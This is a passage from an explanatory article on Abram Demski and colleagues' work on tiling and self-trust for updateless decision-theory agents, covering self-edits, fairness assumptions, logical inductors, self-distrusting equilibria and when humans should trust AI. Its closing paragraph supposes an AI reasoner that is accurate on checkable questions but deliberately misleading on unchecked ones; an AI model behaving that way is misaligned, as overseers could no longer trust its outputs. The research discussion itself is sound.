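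X could behave exactly the same without editing its code. It would pretend to make the edit at noon, then choose the right-hand box at midnight. This version without edits is the *effective policy*. To find it, Demski and colleagues replace each edit with a pretence that looks the same from outside, write the edit's result into the policy, and repeat until no edits are left. They assume this process always ends in a single policy, which rules out edits that keep undoing each other. They also assume edits never fail.

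The theorems show only that X never *strictly prefers* an edit. X might still make one that it considers just as good as leaving itself alone.

### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

The agents use updateless decision theory, so they judge their options by the beliefs they had before they observed anything. Wei Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When the agent observes o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

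E[u, given that I take action a when I observe o],

where u is the agent's utility and E is the average it expects according to its prior. Dai's revision of 2010, UDT 1.1, chooses everything at once. The agent follows the policy π with the highest value of

E[u, given that my policy is π].

Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red button or a green one. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second try, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

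Say the agent's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other try. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so UDT 1.0 presses red each time and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice. (If the agent could not tell the two tries apart, a single choice would settle both, and UDT 1.0 would press green too.)

The UDT 1.0 agent has a good reason to edit itself here. Pressing green on the first try and committing itself to green on the second would be worth $10 to it, compared with $4 for pressing red.

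### A theorem about whole policies

No agent will keep its code unchanged in every possible world. If someone offered X a million units to edit its code, X would do it, however much it trusted itself. A tiling theorem therefore has to assume that the world is fair in some sense. Demski and colleagues think it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python.

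The first fairness assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any policy that contains an edit therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains none. This leads almost directly to Theorem 1, that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that contains an edit.

This involves no trust between one decision and another, because X settles its noon and midnight actions in the same calculation and leaves its midnight self nothing to decide. A bounded agent has to leave most of the planning to its later self, so it could not work like this. Demski and colleagues want a result that meets what they call the *Vingean Principle*. The principle, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is that trust must not depend on predicting what the trustee will do.

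### Assuming that good policies contain good actions

UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, because at noon X can still be uncertain about what it will do at midnight. But the two-button example shows that UDT 1.0 does not tile in general, so Theorem 2 needs another assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if X values some policy at least as highly as the one it actually follows, it also values each individual action in that policy at least as highly as the action it actually takes at the same observation.

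The agent with the buttons violates this. It values two green presses at $10 and two red presses at $5, but one green press at $2 and one red press at $4.

Suppose that X edits its code at noon because it strictly prefers this to every ordinary action. By Policy Fairness, X's effective policy, under which X pretends to edit at noon, is worth as much as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, X must then value pretending at least as highly as the real edit. But pretending is an ordinary action, so X does not strictly prefer the edit to every ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

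The proof is valid, but Policy Coordination comes close to assuming what X was supposed to establish. X trusts itself because we have assumed that it thinks its choices fit together well, not because it has worked out anything about how it makes them. Demski and colleagues themselves call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### Trusting a choice without knowing it

Theorem 3 uses five narrower assumptions. One of them, *Limited Self-Modification*, requires each edit to fix exactly one action, at some other observation, and that action cannot be another edit. The proof then only has to cover two choices at a time.

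Suppose that the small box at noon is worth 3 units to X. X currently estimates that the left-hand box at midnight is worth 5 and the right-hand box 7, and it adds the values of the boxes it opens. The proof has to cover every edit, including foolish ones. One such edit takes up X's turn at noon and makes X open the left-hand box at midnight.

1. By *Fine-Grained Fairness*, the edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to edit, given that X will open the left-hand box at midnight anyway. That is 0 + 5 = 5.
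2. Pretending is only one of the ordinary things X could do at noon. The best of them is to open the small box, which brings the total to 3 + 5 = 8.
3. The left-hand box is only one of the things X could open at midnight. The best pair of actions is the small box and then the right-hand box, worth 3 + 7 = 10.
4. X now stops specifying its midnight action. It supposes instead that at midnight it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair, without saying which action that is. *Faith in Joint Argmax* is the assumption that X values this at least as highly as the best pair it can name, so the total is still at least 10. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
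5. At midnight X will not actually compare pairs. It will follow UDT 1.0 and look for the best midnight action by itself. *Action Coordination* is the assumption that X is certain the two methods pick the same action, so the total does not change.
6. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, X is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at midnight. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing to what X already believes, and X can drop the supposition.

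Opening the small box at noon and leaving the midnight choice open is worth at least 10, while the edit is worth 5. The same argument applies to any permitted edit, so X never strictly prefers to make one.

The agent with the two buttons fails at step 5. Red looks like the better second press when that press is considered alone, but the best pair is two green presses.

This result is Vingean because X never needs to know which box it will open at midnight. It knows the rule it will follow, and concludes from this that it can leave the choice to its later self. An earlier version of the proof, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, assumed that learning one of its actions would never change which other action X thought was best.

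### What an unknown choice is worth

Most of the steps are harmless, but step 4 is not. To see how much depends on it, suppose X can make an edit at noon that commits it to the right-hand box without giving up the small box. This edit is worth 10 from the start, and steps 2 and 3 add nothing. X will decline the edit only if it values its free midnight choice at 7 or more, because the edit would guarantee it a box it now values at 7.

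X might value the free choice at less than that. If it thinks its midnight self will pick a box at random, the choice is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 7 = 6, and X gains 1 unit by fixing the right-hand box. Even if X thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its midnight self will misread its own estimates and open the wrong box, the choice is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and X gains 0.4 units by making the edit.

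X might also value the free choice at more than 7. Suppose the right-hand box certainly contains 7 units, while the left-hand box contains 9 if the millionth digit of π is even and 1 if it is odd. At noon X has no time to compute the digit, so its estimates are again 5 and 7. If X expects to compute the digit before it chooses, it expects to open the left-hand box if the digit is even and the right-hand box if it is odd. It then values the free choice at ½ × 9 + ½ × 7 = 8, so fixing the right-hand box would lose 1 unit.

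Faith in Joint Argmax requires X to meet this condition for every pair of choices. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that the requirement is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because X's estimate of an unknown choice has to be as good as if X knew the choice. A bounded agent could easily know that at midnight it will pick whatever looks best then, without being sure how well that choice will turn out.

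Expected growth makes the assumption much easier to believe. If X will have computed the digit, a wrong choice gets it 7 instead of 9, or 1 instead of 7, which averages 4. With a one in five chance of choosing wrongly, the free choice is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, which is still better than the edit. X could tolerate up to a 25 per cent chance of error, whereas it could tolerate none if it expected to learn nothing.

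However, the theorem does not model growth. It uses a single set of beliefs for both choices, so the midnight X would have the same estimates, 5 and 7, and open the right-hand box. The true value of the free choice is then 7, and an X that values it at 8 is overestimating its later self. Demski and colleagues point out that the assumption permits this overestimate, but an overestimate is not a good reason for trust.

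New information doesn't fit into Limited Self-Modification either. Suppose a scanner tells X before midnight which box is better. Its reading is part of what X observes, so "midnight with a reading of left" and "midnight with a reading of right" are different observations, and a permitted edit can fix X's action at only one of them. The limit therefore rules out an edit that makes X open the right-hand box whatever it learns, which is the kind of edit that an agent expecting to learn should refuse.

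Demski and colleagues call their restrictions on edits severe and expect that others can loosen them considerably, though not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can never find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. They also note that the proof requires X to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 scheme for probabilities that refer to themselves could handle this without contradiction, but no program can compute the probabilities it describes.

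### When any action might do damage

*Understanding Trust* treats edits as a separate class of actions that always work and have known effects. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this sharp distinction. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

In a physical machine, an action can also change later behaviour. Suppose the small box is still worth 3 units by itself, but opening it gives off a spark that X thinks has a 10 per cent chance of scrambling its midnight choice. If X values that choice at 8 when it is intact and at 6 when it is random, the risk subtracts 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units, and the small box is worth 2.8. If X valued its intact choice at only 5, it would expect a random choice to be better, and the box would be worth 3.1.

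An agent that trusts its later self will therefore take some care not to damage it, while an agent that doesn't may be careless or even damage it deliberately. This also removes the earlier model's awkward requirement that someone decide beforehand which actions count as edits.

### Treating one's own thoughts as observations

A theorem that covered growth would need an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks. Demski and colleagues start from the logical inductor, whose beliefs are prices in a market for mathematical sentences. UDT requires a set of possible observations with a probability for each, but a logical inductor's beliefs change through calculation as well as observation. They therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation, so a policy gives an action for every list of beliefs the agent might have.

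A logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences on any given day. A sentence that states all of those prices is far longer than any of the priced sentences, so the inductor has no price for it, and UDT has no probability to use.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution, *Bayesian logical induction*, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. It leaves the prices of the shorter sentences almost unchanged and sets new ones for the very long sentences. No trader buys or sells the long sentences, so their prices can be chosen freely without making the market exploitable. Eisenstat chooses them so that each day's change in prices amounts to learning one fact, namely what the new price list is. The logical inductor's expectation of no net change, which was only approximate before, must then hold exactly for every sentence φ:

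Pₙ₋₁(φ) = the sum, over every possible list Q, of Pₙ₋₁(the day-n list is Q) × Q(φ).

A single set of probabilities for the lists has to give the right average for every sentence on them. Eisenstat rounds the prices to keep the number of possible lists finite, and the rounding has to become finer very quickly as the days go by.

These conditions leave a loophole, because X could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. X would then have considered any actual change impossible. This certainty would probably also conflict with X's ordinary prices, since a logical inductor learns from experience that its prices change.

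Demski and colleagues therefore suggest further conditions. One is that X's expectation for a sum should equal the sum of its expectations for the parts. Another, which Martín Soto proposed, is that X should believe each instance of a general statement at least roughly as strongly as the statement itself, even if the instance is too long for the market to price. This would help X extend what it knows about the consequences of its actions to the very long sentences that UDT needs.

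They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with agents of this kind, but have not proved one. Demski and Soto had already found conditions under which a logical inductor could use a form of UDT. By their own account, that form was not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unrefereed web manuscript from 2026, keeps the argument of Theorem 3 but lets each assumption be slightly false. It argues that the errors shrink as the agent learns.

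The first part is simple and looks right. If X undervalues its free midnight choice by at most ε, no edit can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε, because the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error. In the earlier example, X valued the free choice at 6 when it could have fixed a box worth 7, and the edit gained it exactly 1 unit.

The manuscript then considers an X that faces the same pair of choices repeatedly. It relies on a 2023 theory of bounded inductive agents by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Such an agent has a set of hypotheses, each recommending an action and promising a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to earn, the agent keeps testing it until the record shows that the rewards fall short of the promises. The agent also cannot keep expecting more than it earns. The manuscript argues that the average gap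 between the best pair of actions and the pair X chooses therefore falls to zero, and that similar reasoning applies to the errors in the other steps.

Some of the remaining assumptions are strong, such as the assumption that X's action at noon carries no information about what it will do at midnight. In the manuscript's example of why this matters, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what X does at the other observation, and an alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if X takes the action that gives the higher values at the other observation only when it chooses the alternative at this one, the first is really worth 0.2 and the alternative 0.8.

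Several of the results also assume that the action with the highest true value at noon is not an edit. This assumption seems very close to the conclusion, much as Policy Coordination was in Theorem 2.

One result avoids both assumptions by having X explore. X tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently, and so learns what each pair is worth. It never has to try an irreversible edit, because under Fine-Grained Fairness an edit is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions. The result requires instead that the same choices keep coming up, with average rewards that do not change. According to the manuscript, it therefore does not help an agent that chooses only once.

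A guarantee about averages is also weaker for edits than for most other decisions. Suppose X wrongly prefers an edit by 1 unit only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million days, its seven errors average 0.000007 units a day, and the average keeps falling. If X can undo its edits, these errors hardly matter. If it can't, the error on day 1 may be permanent. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor runs on a separate inductor, as a newly built agent would.

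### Agents that stay stuck in distrust

An agent can satisfy the definition of trust and still be in a bad position. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a forum post, treats each moment of an agent as a player in a game. Each player sees the earlier players' actions, has beliefs about what later players will do, and chooses an action. All of them aim to maximize the agent's total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent is *locally rational* if no player expects to increase that total by changing only its own choice.

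The post shows that such an agent can do badly forever, even if it always predicts its later selves correctly. For example, suppose that each day X can open a large box worth 2 units, a small box worth 1, or an empty one, and that a reward loses 10 per cent of its value with each day's delay. X opens the small box every day because it believes, correctly, that if it ever opens anything else, all its later selves will open only empty boxes.

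Opening the small box forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units. Opening the large box today is worth 2 units and nothing afterwards, so today's X opens the small box. Every later X does the same. If every X opened the large box, the total would be 20 units.

An edit that fixes a single action does not help X. If X opens the large box today and also makes tomorrow's self open it, the total is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 units, which is less than 10. X would have to fix its actions for the next six days for the edits to be worth making. So if X can only make edits that fix a single action, it does not prefer to modify itself, and by Demski and colleagues' definition it trusts itself. Theorem 3 considers only edits of this kind, so its conclusion can hold for an agent that gets half of what it could.

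People have similar trouble. In one of the post's examples, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late every night, because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. One remedy is a kind of edit, such as an alarm clock that is hard to turn off. The economist Robert Strotz discussed such devices in 1955. He also suggested choosing only plans that one's later selves will follow, even if that means giving up the best plan.

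X's later selves might not carry out the threat. If X opened the large box one day, the next day's X would gain nothing by opening an empty one. Game theorists often exclude threats that nobody would have a reason to carry out. The post does not exclude them entirely, because people and institutions sometimes punish even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Its own conjecture is that agents escape such traps through a shared identity. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a recovering alcoholic keeps to a rule against drinking and expects her later selves to keep to it too, without working out each evening how one drink would affect her predictions about next month. This would take much less calculation than modelling every later self in detail, but the conjecture doesn't yet have an exact statement or a proof. A shared identity could also contribute to the problem, since an X that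 thinks of itself as unreliable may keep opening the small box.

### Trusting a different reasoner

All three theorems concern an agent and its own later choices. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he can imagine researchers solving tiling for logically uncertain agents without learning much about when people should trust AI systems. He expects such results to apply mainly to AI systems judging other AI systems, and only when their values are completely settled.

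Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a page about the research he supervises for the MATS mentoring programme. He instead studies trust between updateful agents, as a slightly closer model of what happens in AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second.

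Working with updateful agents leaves some known problems unsolved. Demski's *Coherent Care* (LessWrong, February 2026) describes a choice between two transparent boxes. Omega always fills the small box with money, and fills the large one only if you would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. You see that both are full. The two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, recommend taking both boxes, since the money is already there.

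An agent that follows either theory never finds the large box full. As in counterfactual mugging, the agent's earlier self would want to rewrite its later self, so a theory of trust for updateful agents must either exclude such cases or include them as cases where trust fails.

The self-trust theorem does not apply to the two inductors, because it concerns one inductor's prices on different days. But if X can observe Y's prices, it seems that X would in effect learn to defer to Y on the kinds of questions where Y has been more accurate. Suppose that for a long series of sentences, Y's price is 90 cents and X's is 50 cents, and nine in ten of the sentences turn out to be true. A trader in X's market who buys whenever Y's price is high makes an average of 40 cents a share. X's prices would have to move towards Y's, or this trader could exploit X without limit.

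This works only where the answers eventually arrive and X can recognise the kind of question from what it observes. Y might be accurate on every question X will be able to check and misleading on the rest. According to an earlier version of Demski's MATS page, intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, and often do so on purpose. A trader who suspected Y of this could bet against its prices on the unchecked questions, but could not profit until some of the answers came in.
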